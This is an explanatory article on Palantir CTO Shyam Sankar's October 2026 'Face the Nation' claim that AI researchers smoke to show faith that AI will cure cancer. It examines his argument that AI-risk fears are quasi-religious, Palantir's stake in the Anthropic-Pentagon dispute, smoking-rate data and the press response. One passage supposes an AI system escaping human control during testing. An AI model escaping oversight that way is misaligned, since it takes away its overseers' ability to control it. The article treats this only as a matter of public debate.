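# Shyam Sankar's claim that AI researchers smoke because they expect AI to cure cancer

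## What did Sankar say, and where?

On October 11, 2026, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, said that many AI researchers had started smoking to show one another how strongly they believe in AI. He explained that taking up smoking can show a researcher's certainty that AI will cure cancer. Sankar made the claim in an interview with Margaret Brennan for "Face the Nation", a weekly news program on the American television network CBS. He named no researchers and gave no evidence. Within two days, several news sites had run headlines about the smoking remark, although it took up only a few sentences of an interview that also covered military targeting and the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers.

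### Sankar, Palantir and the program

Sankar has spent most of his career at Palantir. He joined in 2006, according to *Shyam Sankar*, a profile on the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI. A biography also titled *Shyam Sankar*, from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank where he used to be a trustee, lists him as employee number 13. It also credits him with the idea of the "forward deployed engineer", who works alongside the customer and adapts the software on the spot. He has engineering degrees from Cornell and Stanford.

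He is also a public advocate of rearmament. In *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons*, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale warmly introduces him as a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve and the author of *Mobilize*, a book about rebuilding American industry to prevent a war between great powers. While promoting the book in March 2026, Sankar told reporters that it was in the "national interest" for AI companies to work with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026).

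Palantir sells software that analyzes large amounts of data quickly. PBS News Hour's *New book looks inside controversial tech firm Palantir* (2026) lists government agencies, the military and major corporations as its customers. An older television report, CBS News' *Data-mining company Palantir Technologies sparks privacy concerns*, mentions work for the CIA, the US Army and the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and criticism of how much data the company combines for its clients.

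Palantir's customers can run other companies' AI models inside its products, which bears on what Sankar might know about AI researchers. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, explains that the Pentagon uses a Palantir product called the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the company's safeguards on military use. Sankar told Brennan that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with others, including models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three weeks later, he said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and that he did not regret doing so, according to Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*. So he does business with some of the laboratories whose staff he was presumably describing, and he could easily have picked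 up gossip from them, though he did not say that he had.

"Face the Nation" is a Sunday morning political interview program that CBS has run since November 1954. The network's own description, *Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan*, lists elected officials, policy experts and foreign leaders as the program's usual guests. The October 11 edition aired 23 days before the US midterm elections. Sankar was listed fifth, after the homeland security secretary, two senators and a congressman running for the Senate, and was the only guest from a company.

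Two terms recur in his part of the program. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it, though people in the field disagree about exactly where the threshold lies.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that part of the movement works on the dangers of AI and that many members have taken jobs at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, often in AI safety. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some effective altruists do no work on AI, and some safety researchers do not belong to the movement.

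### The exchange

Two versions of the exchange circulated. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, reprinted a long extract from CBS's transcript. *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), on the San Francisco news site SFist, quoted the text that an X account called Fireside Alpha posted with a video clip on the day of the interview. The wording is nearly identical, but one of the small differences changes how a reader is likely to take the remark.

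The clip starts slightly earlier. Sankar had been arguing that effective altruism drives much of the fear about AI, and he called the warnings "a theological critique" that people should weigh against the facts. He then said there was "a profound truth" in Pascal's saying that every human being has a "god-shaped hole" in the heart. Writers often credit the phrase to Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician and religious thinker. Sankar said that many of the people in Silicon Valley who are building AI have "filled that hole with the machine God of AGI".

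Sankar then said there were "so many interesting stories around this" and gave the smoking remark as an example. He said that "so many AI researchers have started smoking", and that they do it to signal to other researchers how much they believe in AI. He began another sentence, "I believe so much", but Brennan cut in, and CBS's transcript marks crosstalk at that point.

"What? That makes no sense," she said. This was a reasonable reaction, because Sankar had told her that researchers smoke to show faith in AI but had not yet mentioned cancer, which connects the smoking to the faith. So we can infer little from her objection about what she thought of the full explanation. She started to ask something else ("What do you think"), and Sankar talked over her in turn.

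Sankar returned to the sentence he had dropped: "I believe so much in AI that it's going to cure cancer." He followed it with a poker metaphor for betting everything, "I'm showing you my chips are all in." In other words, the smoker bets his or her own health on AI in front of colleagues. Sankar closed by describing "this mass psychosis, social delusion around it". In the CBS transcript, he added that he thought it was getting in the way of what is actually happening with AI, but the clip text omits that clause.

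When Sankar said "I believe so much in AI", he was almost certainly speaking as an imagined researcher who lights a cigarette and explains why to a colleague, though in print the line looks like his own belief. He had started the line before Brennan interrupted, directly after saying that researchers want to signal how much they believe, so it continues that thought rather than answering her. The line about chips also makes sense only if a smoker says it, and Sankar was not claiming to be one. He is very unlikely to have meant the speech as his own, since he called the whole thing a psychosis immediately afterward.

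The crosstalk makes it easy to miss that Sankar is voicing somebody else, and Fireside Alpha's text of the clip makes it even easier. It drops the false start and gives Brennan a complete question, "What do you think?", which she never finishes in the CBS version. Sankar's next words, "I believe so much in AI that it's going to cure cancer", then read like his own opinion. TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) correctly puts the sentences about belief and chips inside a second pair of quotation marks, so they read as somebody else's speech.

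### What he asserted and what he left out

Sankar claimed that many AI researchers ("so many") have recently taken up smoking ("have started") to signal to their peers that they believe in AI. A researcher who has smoked since college would not count, nor would one who began last year because of stress or for the company on cigarette breaks. Someone who privately expects medicine to have solved lung cancer by the time it matters would not count either, unless that person also smokes in order to be seen doing it.

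Sankar left out nearly everything that would let anyone check this. He spoke of Silicon Valley in general, but did not name the smokers or say which laboratory, company or office they worked in. Gruber guessed Anthropic, but nothing Sankar said points to it. Sankar also gave no number for the "so many" researchers who smoke. Stan reports that he put the number of AI researchers in America at roughly 2,000, so the phrase could mean a dozen people who made an impression on him, or several hundred.

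Sankar also did not say how he knew. He did not claim to have watched anyone do it or to have heard a researcher give this reason. The best clue is his introduction, which suggests hearsay, since he offered the smoking as one of the "interesting stories" that people tell about belief in AGI. Such stories can be true, or can begin as one person's joke and grow as others repeat it, and Sankar gave his audience no way to tell which this was. He still presented it as fact, without a qualifier such as "I've heard" or "apparently".

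Sankar also never said whether he expects AI to cure cancer. Maxwell writes that he "ridiculed the idea", and his words can be read that way, but the "it" in "social delusion around it" could refer to the smoking, to faith in AGI, or to belief in AI generally. Sankar certainly mocked the display of smoking, but a person can think that AI will eventually cure many cancers and still consider it deluded to take up cigarettes because of that hope.

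### Did CBS broadcast it?

CBS published the full interview, but according to a note at the top of CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), only "a portion" of it aired on the October 11 program. The wording looks deliberate, because when the head of the AI company Hugging Face appeared in August, CBS News described that transcript simply as one of an interview that aired. CBS also released two videos featuring Sankar, one of the second half of the show and one of the full interview.

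Brennan and Sankar seem to have recorded the conversation in advance. CBS time-stamped the transcript 10:31 a.m. Eastern, one minute after the program usually starts, but Sankar appeared in the second half. If so, producers would have had time to cut the conversation.

It is unconfirmed whether CBS broadcast the smoking exchange. The note on the transcript does not identify the portion that aired, and press reports treat the interview and the broadcast as the same thing. Stan has Sankar speaking "on" the program, and Gruber describes the extract as coming from the transcript of Sunday's show. The clip on X proves that video of the exchange was public the same day, but it could have come from the full interview, which CBS had released as a video. CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Oct. 11, 2026* (2026), posted at 1:48 that afternoon, is the record of the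 program as it aired and could be checked for the exchange. Until someone checks it, it is safe to say only that Sankar made the remark in an interview for "Face the Nation" and that CBS published it on October 11.

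## What was he arguing about AI researchers?

Sankar told the smoking story to argue that much of the fear about AI comes from a belief system and is weak evidence about AI itself. He means the fear of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Many of the people who warn about this risk build AI for a living. Sankar thinks they got the worry from effective altruism and not from their work, so the public should weigh it against what AI is doing in practice. His argument has more substance than the word "cult" suggests, but it doesn't prove everything he wants it to.

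### Why he calls the warnings theological

Sankar's argument starts with the claim that "the vast majority" of AI researchers in the United States subscribe to the worldview of effective altruism. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he gave no evidence for this either. If he is right, a long list of worried researchers is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Agreement among 500 researchers would be a lot of evidence if each had studied AI systems and separately concluded that they were dangerous, but it would amount to little more than one opinion if all 500 had picked up the idea from the same friends and the same reading before they studied anything.

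Sankar also thinks that the fear is older than the technology. He called it "almost like a religion" and said that these people had been thinking about AI doomsday scenarios since the early 2000s. No AI system of that time could write a useful program or hold a sensible conversation, so the fear can't have come from how the systems behaved. A warning is good evidence of danger only if the person giving it would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Someone who has expected disaster for twenty years would likely predict it whatever the latest model did, so hearing the prediction again shouldn't change our minds much.

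His example was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently quit Anthropic. According to Stan, Sankar cited Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will end humanity, and called this a theological critique, not a scientific one. He presumably meant that nobody had measured the 10% and that no experiment could show it to be wrong. (If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave survival a 90% chance can say that the forecast was fine.)

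If the warnings carry so little information, people should look at how AI is being used, and Sankar gives many examples. He told Brennan that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. On a 40-hour week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. He denied that AI picks the targets. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says ‘every day we’re making progress’* (O'Brien, 2026) includes his example of a submarine parts maker that used AI to cut its production planning from two weeks to under an hour and then added a third shift.

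All of this is a decent reason to discount some warnings, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that AI is safe. If we ignore everyone who decided in advance, the question is still open. Sankar's examples don't settle it, because the warnings are mostly about future systems far more capable than the ones that plan production today. It's also not obvious that faster planning of air strikes should reassure anyone. In the same interview, Brennan asked Sankar about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

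In an October 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Sankar granted that the models would get better, but asked why anyone expects a "cliff" at which they "somehow turn us into house cats". Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion* quotes the exchange. This is probably the best part of his case, since it is about AI rather than the people who study it. Anyone who predicts a sudden break with past experience ought to explain what would cause it. However, steady improvement could also end in a system that people can't control, so a person can share his doubts about the cliff and still be worried. Much then depends on whether engineers would notice and fix each new problem before the next, more capable system arrived.

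The history also fits poorly with his argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the age of effective altruism at roughly 15 years, so it began around 2011. If people were already worrying about AI in the early 2000s, they didn't get the worry from effective altruism. The idea came before the movement, which may well have spread it and helped to pay for work on it.

Stan credits the 10% figure to Coxon but gives no period, which makes it hard to interpret. A 10% chance of extinction within five years is about 2% a year, while 10% spread over a century is about 0.1% a year. Someone who believes the five-year version should want drastic action immediately, while someone who believes the other has time to do research first. Putting a probability on a one-time event isn't especially religious, either. Forecasters do it for wars and elections, and listeners can reasonably ask how they arrived at the number.

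### One belief behind both dread and hope

Sankar described effective altruism as "millenarian doomsday cult meets messianic complex". Millenarian movements expect the present world to end soon, usually in a catastrophe, and be replaced by a much better one. A person with a messianic complex feels destined to save everybody else.

Sankar accuses AI researchers of two things that don't obviously go together. Most of his complaint is about people who expect AI to kill everyone, while the smoking story is about people who expect it to cure cancer and trust it enough to risk their lungs. He traces both expectations to the belief that AGI will have something like the power of a god. People who believe this may expect AGI to end the world or to heal the sick, or may think the outcome depends on whether they personally do a good job.

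He has a point, since people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely than others to expect both catastrophe and miracles. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and expect wonderful medicine in most of the remaining 90%. Sankar made the same point with less mockery in an opinion article for Fox News, where he wrote that "the utopians and the doomers commit the same error" and that both neglect human agency. He argued that AI "is not a divinity" and can't eliminate jobs on its own, and that people will use it to cut jobs or to create them.

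But the accusation that the belief is religious is hard to disprove, because it fits researchers who warn about AI and researchers who are excited about it equally well. Sankar makes a similar objection to Coxon's 10%. Calling the belief religious also doesn't settle whether it is true, since how powerful AI will become is a question about technology, and a person might hold the correct answer with religious fervor.

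### What he would do instead

In the Fox News article, Sankar describes AI as a tool that American workers should control. He wants nurses, manufacturing technicians and other practitioners, not academics, consultants or lawyers, to shape policy. He rejects "AI governance" committees, which he says exist to slow things down and concentrate power in managers. He argues that AI development should put American workers and industry first, partly because of China, where he says manufacturing productivity grows 6% a year, compared with 0.4% in the United States.

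Sankar also argues for AI on national security grounds. In Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, he says the country can deter an enemy only if it can build weapons fast enough, and that AI can make that possible. His company, Palantir, took the same position in a short manifesto in April, described by Fortune (2026). It argued that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI and that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. If that is true, an American slowdown has a real downside, and people who want one should say how they would get China to join. But racing China would not make the technology safer, since both countries could be heading toward the same accident.

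If harm depends on what people choose to do with AI, as Sankar says, then the natural policy is to regulate particular uses and expect companies to engineer their products safely. Agencies that already oversee medicines or aircraft could oversee AI in those fields, and there would be little need for a new general AI regulator.

One problem with this is that it assumes AI will stay under human control, which the worried researchers don't accept. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explains, the effective altruists who work on AI safety want guardrails that keep AI from escaping that control. A system that escaped during testing would do its damage before any hospital or airline had used it, so agencies that regulate uses would have had no reason to look at it. The real disagreement between Sankar and the people he was describing is about whether this could happen, and he can't settle it by calling AI a tool.

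The other problem, which applies even if Sankar is right about that, is that the existing agencies may not work. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, shares his impatience with doomsday talk but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Bode argues that the talk distracts from a much deadlier problem, that the American regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function. If so, leaving AI to them would leave it unregulated.

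### Earlier versions of the argument

A year before he appeared on CBS, Sankar told Douthat that secular people in the technology industry were filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’*. The cigarettes seem to have been a new illustration of the same argument.

In the Douthat interview he also gave a more cynical explanation. He called Silicon Valley's doomerism "a fund-raising shtick" in which AI companies tell investors that the technology is powerful enough to cause mass unemployment, so they had better buy in or be poor. The Fox News article likewise calls talk of job losses "a ploy" to attract investors, drive media attention and consolidate political power. This doesn't fit easily with the smoking story, because people can make a sales pitch without believing it, whereas the smokers are supposed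 to believe in AI strongly enough to risk their health. Both could be true of one company if the executives were selling and the staff were sincere. Sankar has not said which he thinks is more common, which matters because a warning made as a sales pitch deserves less attention than one that is sincere but mistaken.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had already criticized effective altruists in *The Technological Republic*, a book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska. According to Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy*, his complaint is that effective altruists are afraid of big ideas, so they reduce hard moral problems to simple sums about utility. Sankar's criticism is nearly the opposite, that they believe in far too much and have a messianic complex. The two men agree mainly that the movement is bad for the technology industry.

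Sankar has consistently made much the same case for AI as a tool for workers. He told Fox News that people should think of it that way, and that they are "too enamored with AI as a concept." He said the industrial companies he knows are hiring more people as AI makes them more efficient.

### Why the subject came up that fall

By the time Sankar spoke with Brennan, Americans had been arguing about AI and extinction for a month. Coxon quit Anthropic on September 8. Bode, who was unimpressed, describes a 27-year-old who had worked there for only four months and left believing that AI poses an existential risk to humankind. The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation. By the next day, Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, was already discussing ways to prevent an AI catastrophe and the "tremendous roadblocks" each one faced.

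Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay that called for a slowdown across the leading AI companies and warned of an existential threat to society, as PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026) reported on September 14. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, was also warning about the dangers, according to Sorace and Price's *Trump blasts AI ‘conspiracy’ as Altman, Amodei warn of dangers* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, said that "this is becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

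Sankar took the president's side and went further. In mid-September he posted on X that some safety advocates associated with effective altruism were politicizing the debate over regulation. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) took its headline from Sankar's own description of events. It reported that he blamed the movement for needless panic, and also cited Trump's remark that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax". A day later, Bolt (2026) gave a conservative audience a similar account of Sankar's views in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*.

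Effective altruism was a convenient target. Most Americans who had heard of it probably knew it through Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who championed the movement and later received a 25-year sentence for fraud. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is aligned with the movement, also lobbies for AI regulation. On September 23, Fortune ran an article on how effective altruism had gone from a fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain. The lobbying gives Sankar's complaint about politics a factual basis, but it is absurd to call it an "attempted coup", because groups that want a law are supposed to ask legislators for one.

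The events of September also weaken his theory in one respect. Resigning is a poor way to raise money, so the "shtick" explanation doesn't fit Coxon. It fits Amodei and Altman better, because a chief executive who calls a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, though investors don't usually want to hear that the company should slow down.

### What Palantir stood to gain

Palantir also had a stake in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", and Amodei said that he could not accept this "in good conscience". The government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, then signed an agreement with OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, explained in March that this was dangerous for Palantir because Claude was among the most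 capable outside models in its products, and without it Palantir would have had to rebuild in the middle of its contracts. The Pentagon later applied the label and stopped using Claude.

When Sankar attacked the beliefs behind AI safety in October, that kind of thinking had recently disrupted Palantir's main argument to customers, that its military software is reliable. He said that switching away from Claude had no operational impact and that the freedom to choose and change models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. This is a good pitch if models are interchangeable, but a weaker one if a single lab is about to build a machine god, because customers would want that lab's system and might not care much about the software around it. Palantir is therefore better off if AI is a tool, as Sankar says it is.

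Karp also warned in March that if technology companies took away white-collar jobs while refusing to serve the military, the government would nationalize the industry. Public fear of AI makes nationalization more likely, so Palantir has reason to want people calmer.

Douthat put a more personal version to Sankar in 2025, saying that Sankar had an interest in convincing himself that the moral stakes of his work would always be limited. This seems fair, because Sankar sells AI to armies, and that is easier to live with if he believes AI can't get out of control.

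Still, Palantir continued to work with Anthropic, and telling a national audience that a supplier's employees belong to a cult makes little commercial sense. Sankar had also been saying much the same thing before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, so the quarrel can't have given him the idea, though it may have made him angrier.

Sankar's commercial position is a good reason to check his factual claims, especially those he gave no evidence for, such as the one about smoking. But it isn't a reason to think he is wrong about AI. Similarly, he wants listeners to doubt the researchers because of where their beliefs came from, but those beliefs could be true even if they are quasi-religious.

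## Is there evidence that AI researchers have taken up smoking?

There is very little evidence that AI researchers have taken up smoking. No AI researcher quoted in the coverage of Sankar's remark says they took it up, let alone that they did it to show faith in AI. The closest support is a quip from the head of a startup, published a few weeks before Sankar spoke. Some AI researchers surely do smoke, because a few percent of highly educated Americans do. At that rate, between 60 and 140 AI researchers would smoke, and Sankar could have heard stories about them.

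### Testimony from researchers

The best evidence would be testimony from a researcher who smokes because they expect AI to cure cancer, or from a colleague who has seen this happen. Quiroz-Gutierrez, Maxwell and Gruber all wrote about the remark within five days, and none of them quotes such a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it is unclear how many researchers smoke for this reason. Gruber plainly hoped the story was true but added nothing to it. None of the articles quotes anyone from a laboratory denying it, either.

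This silence is some evidence against the claim, because a habit meant as a signal has to be seen by other people. If 200 researchers were doing it, many more colleagues, housemates and former employees would have seen them, and at least one would probably have mentioned it once the story was in the news. But reporters who write up a television clip in two days may not have called anyone, and an employee has little to gain by telling a journalist that colleagues smoke for a silly reason. So the silence is decent evidence against "so many" but weak evidence against a handful, since five friends who smoke as a running joke could easily have escaped notice.

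### The founders who smoke

Business Insider published an article about smoking in Silicon Valley in September 2026. According to Maxwell, it reported that some startup founders had taken up cigarettes partly to network, since a cigarette break lets founders and investors talk for a few relaxed minutes. Smoking also makes a founder stand out in a place known for health optimization. Business Insider added that smoking is still relatively common in Europe and Asia, and that people who moved from there for technology jobs may have brought the habit.

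One of the people it interviewed was Jake Jolis, a general partner at the Los Angeles investment firm Zeno Ventures. Jolis said that founders who smoke can seem less concerned with pleasing investors, which may make investors like them more. He doesn't look for smokers, but he had backed two and both had done well. Two founders are too few to learn anything from. His theory is a little like Sankar's in that both treat smoking as a signal to other people, but the signal Jolis describes is that founders don't care what investors think, which has nothing to do with cancer or AGI.

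Avi Schiffmann, the chief executive of Friend, a startup that makes an AI wearable, came much closer to Sankar's claim. He told Business Insider that by the time a smoker gets lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that." This is the earliest known version of the story.

Schiffmann's remark still isn't an example of what Sankar described. Schiffmann runs a consumer gadget company and was not speaking as an AI researcher. He also gave a reason not to worry about smoking, which is different from smoking to prove a belief. The words "supposed to" suggest he was at least half joking, and it's unclear from the quotation alone whether he smokes.

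Sankar may have gotten his story from this article, or from somebody who had read it. Or the joke may have already been going around and the two men came across it separately, which is plausible because it's an easy joke to think of. The dates fit either explanation. If the article was Sankar's source, Schiffmann's remark can't corroborate his story. Otherwise, the remark shows that people in the industry joke about smoking and the cure for cancer, but many more people will make that joke than will start smoking because of it.

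Later articles made the remark look like stronger evidence than it is. *Røyking er inn* (2026), in the Norwegian daily newspaper Klassekampen, described AI researchers gathering in the smoking corner and quoted Schiffmann in support. Maxwell credits the quotation to Fortune, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, who wrote the Fortune article, took it from Business Insider. A reader of all these articles could easily think that several people had confirmed the habit, when the only evidence is a single remark by a founder.

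### Nicotine pouches at Palantir

Several articles about the smoking remark also mentioned nicotine pouches, which some technology companies give to their staff. In March, Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir and other tech companies are stocking offices with nicotine products* that two nicotine startups, Lucy and Sesh, had installed vending machines in Palantir's Washington office. Palantir pays for the pouches, which are free to employees and guests who are old enough. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's investment firm put $40 million into Sesh.

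The companies do this for productivity. Alex Cohen, who founded the health care startup Hello Patient, noticed tins of Zyn, a brand of nicotine pouch, on the desks of engineers who "were very productive", and brought a fridge of pouches into the office in Austin. Cohen told the Wall Street Journal that he went through two or three a day and "accidentally got addicted", but later told Fortune that he had been exaggerating to be funny. Schiffmann's line may be a joke too, which is a good reason to be careful with it.

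The use of nicotine pouches is almost no evidence of cigarette smoking. A pouch holds nicotine powder, plant fiber and flavoring, and the user tucks it between gum and cheek. There is no smoke, so a researcher who uses one isn't risking his lungs in the expectation that AI will cure cancer. The Hustle's *New Silicon Valley perk*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that many of the technology workers who use nicotine as a stimulant are non-smokers. If anything, free pouches should slightly reduce smoking at work, since people who want nicotine can get it without going outside. Nicotine is addictive, so some pouch users may move on to cigarettes, but their reason for smoking would be nicotine rather than AGI.

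### How many researchers would smoke anyway?

Cigarette smoking in the United States is at a record low. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) estimates that 9.1% of adults smoked in 2025, with a margin of error from 8.6% to 9.7%. The share was 42% in the mid-1960s, according to Fortune (2026).

The rate varies widely with education. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) breaks down the 2024 figures from the same national survey. The table applies some of those rates to the roughly 2,000 AI researchers Sankar said there are in the United States.

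| Group of US adults, 2024 | Share who smoke cigarettes | Smokers among 2,000 people at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | 2.9% | 58 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 3.4% | 68 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% | 84 |
| Financial and professional services | 6.9% | 138 |
| All adults | 9.9% | 198 |
| Ages 25 to 44 | 10.5% | 210 |

The two education rows are probably the best guide, because most AI researchers have degrees, often advanced ones. The row for ages 25 to 44 is probably far too high, because it includes millions of people who left school at 18 and are much more likely to smoke. The professional services row is probably too high as well, because it combines scientific and technical work with administrative support and waste management. An estimate of 60 to 85 smokers seems about right, and 140 would not be surprising.

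Other adjustments don't change this estimate much. Men smoke more than women (11.5% against 8.4%), which raises it if most researchers are men. Smoking is less common in the western states than in the country as a whole, which lowers it. Researchers who grew up in countries where smoking is common might raise it again. The least certain number is Sankar's own figure of 2,000 researchers. If there were 10,000, we should expect 300 to 400 smokers.

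So if Sankar or a friend went to a party with 100 AI researchers, three or four of them would probably be smokers for reasons unrelated to AI. They would be easy to notice, because smokers tend to stand together outside the door. If asked about the health risk, one of them might well answer that AI will have cured cancer by then. A guest could go home with a story about AI researchers smoking because they expect a cure, even though nobody at the party had started smoking because of AI.

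Something similar may be happening among young people in general. *Smoking was supposed to be fading away*, an August 2026 *Scientific American* podcast by Feltman, Kovac and colleagues, discusses a supposed cigarette revival among Gen Z, the generation born between 1997 and 2012. Kovac, who reported the story, called it "more of a vibe". Photographers catch young celebrities with cigarettes, and young adults huddle outside bars to smoke. But only around 5% of Gen Z say they have smoked in the past 30 days, and smoking has fallen faster among them than among older people. Some experts suspect a new surge that is too recent to show up in the surveys. If they are right, some young AI researchers will have started smoking recently for the same reasons as other people their age.

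None of this refutes Sankar's claim, because the rates count everyone who smokes and his claim was about new smokers. Suppose 100 researchers had taken up cigarettes to show their faith in AI. Added to the 58 smokers we would expect from the graduate school rate, they would bring the total to 158, or 7.9% of 2,000. Even then, AI researchers would smoke at a lower rate than Americans overall.

The national survey couldn't have picked it up, either. The 2025 figure comes from interviews with about 24,200 adults, roughly one in every 10,500. At that rate, the interviewers would meet an average of 0.2 AI researchers a year, so they most likely met none. The interviews also ended before 2026, when the fashion that Business Insider described made the news.

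### What a survey would have to ask

Someone would have to survey AI researchers directly, using a different question from the standard one about smoking. The national survey counts people as current smokers only if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days. This works for ordinary smokers, but someone who smokes one cigarette a week at parties to impress colleagues would need almost two years to reach 100. The standard question could therefore classify all the researchers Sankar describes as non-smokers.

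A useful questionnaire would be short and anonymous, and would include something like this:

- Have you smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days? (It should ask about vapes and pouches separately.)
- In what month and year did you start, and were you already working in AI?
- Why did you start? Respondents should answer in their own words, before they see any mention of cancer or AI.
- Do you mostly smoke alone, or with people from work?
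- Has a colleague ever told you, seriously, that he or she smokes because AI will cure cancer?

The last question matters because people are often bad at recognizing their own signaling, or unwilling to admit to it, but will happily describe someone else's. It also makes the survey more likely to detect the habit, since one smoker may have dozens of colleagues. But 30 people could all be describing the same smoker, so the answers would show that the habit exists without showing how common it is.

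The survey wouldn't have to be large. Among 500 researchers chosen at random, we'd expect about 15 smokers if they smoke at the same rate as other people with graduate education, and about 40 if another 100 of the 2,000 had taken up smoking. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big. Getting a random sample is harder, because laboratories don't publish complete staff lists and a link posted on social media would mostly attract people who find the subject funny.

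It would also need a comparison group, such as software engineers of the same age at companies that don't build AI. These engineers go to many of the same parties and can get the same free pouches. If they had taken up smoking at the same rate as the researchers, the belief that AI will cure cancer would be an unlikely explanation.

Sankar has made such a survey harder to run. Since October 11, researchers who smoke have been able to repeat his famous and amusing explanation, whatever their real reason, and a few may even have started smoking because of the story. The most informative answers would come from people who can show that they smoked and gave this reason before he went on television.

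## How did reporters and commentators respond?

Most news sites repeated the smoking remark, and several pointed out that Sankar had offered no evidence. Commentators mostly made fun of the researchers. Nobody seems to have checked whether the story was true, and no reply from the researchers he described has turned up. As the story spread, writers tended to mention fewer smokers and state the claim with more certainty, and a few credited Sankar with things he hadn't said.

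### The news reports

Much of the English-language coverage appeared on Tuesday, October 13, two days after the interview. Stan covered the remark briefly for The Next Web, a technology news site, in an article mainly about the Pentagon replacing Anthropic's models. Stan quoted Sankar's sentence about signaling and correctly noted that Sankar had named no researchers and given no evidence. But the passage doesn't mention cancer, so readers were probably as puzzled by the remark as Brennan was.

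Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune focused on the cigarettes. It opens as if the habit were real, then qualifies this in the next line by attributing the claim to Sankar, "who cited no evidence for the claim". Quiroz-Gutierrez also called the example "seemingly far-fetched". Unfortunately, the article quotes the line about chips but omits the preceding sentence about curing cancer, so Sankar seems to say that he himself is all in and then to diagnose a mass psychosis.

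IBTimes UK's *Some AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking as a 'Flex'* (2026) also noted that Sankar offered no evidence, as did *Les chercheurs en IA se mettent à fumer* on the French programmers' site Developpez.com. In *疯狂！硅谷AI研究员抽烟证明信仰* (2026), published on the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji warned on October 14 that nobody could yet verify the claim independently. But it added that such behavior was not unimaginable, given how some people worship AI.

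These caveats are correct but took very little work. Reporters could have asked Palantir where Sankar heard the story, or asked a few laboratories whether anyone there had started smoking. No article seems to include either answer.

### The jokes

TechSpot filed the story under "WTF?!" and called the smoking a "comically bad idea". Its writer thought the claim "very well may be" true, given "some people's fetishism of AI", and said that, if so, it was "very stupid and a bit sad". The article also raised medical objections to counting on AI to cure cancer.

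TechSpot had two weak reasons for taking the claim seriously. The first was that some people are fanatical about AI, which makes the behavior possible but doesn't show that anyone smokes for this reason. The second was a run of recent articles about smoking in technology circles, but the best known of these, in Business Insider, was about startup founders rather than AI researchers.

The article also suggested that the smokers may instead think "there might not be a future to worry about", partly because of the threat from rogue AI. This would fit Sankar's wider argument at least as well as his own explanation does. He says that most AI researchers belong to a doomsday cult, and people who expect doomsday have a reason not to worry about the long-term harm from smoking.

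Greg Gutfeld, who hosts a comedy talk show on Fox News, discussed the subject in a monologue. Fox News Radio released it as a podcast on October 15 under the title *Why AI Researchers Started Smoking* (2026), which presents the smoking as fact.

The harshest response came the next day from Gruber, who wrote "good god do I hope there is" about whether there was any truth to the story. He called Anthropic's researchers "religious kooks" and closed with "Smoke 'em if you got 'em" and an obscenity. The short, funny post adds no information about smoking, and Gruber plainly enjoyed the story too much to judge it neutrally.

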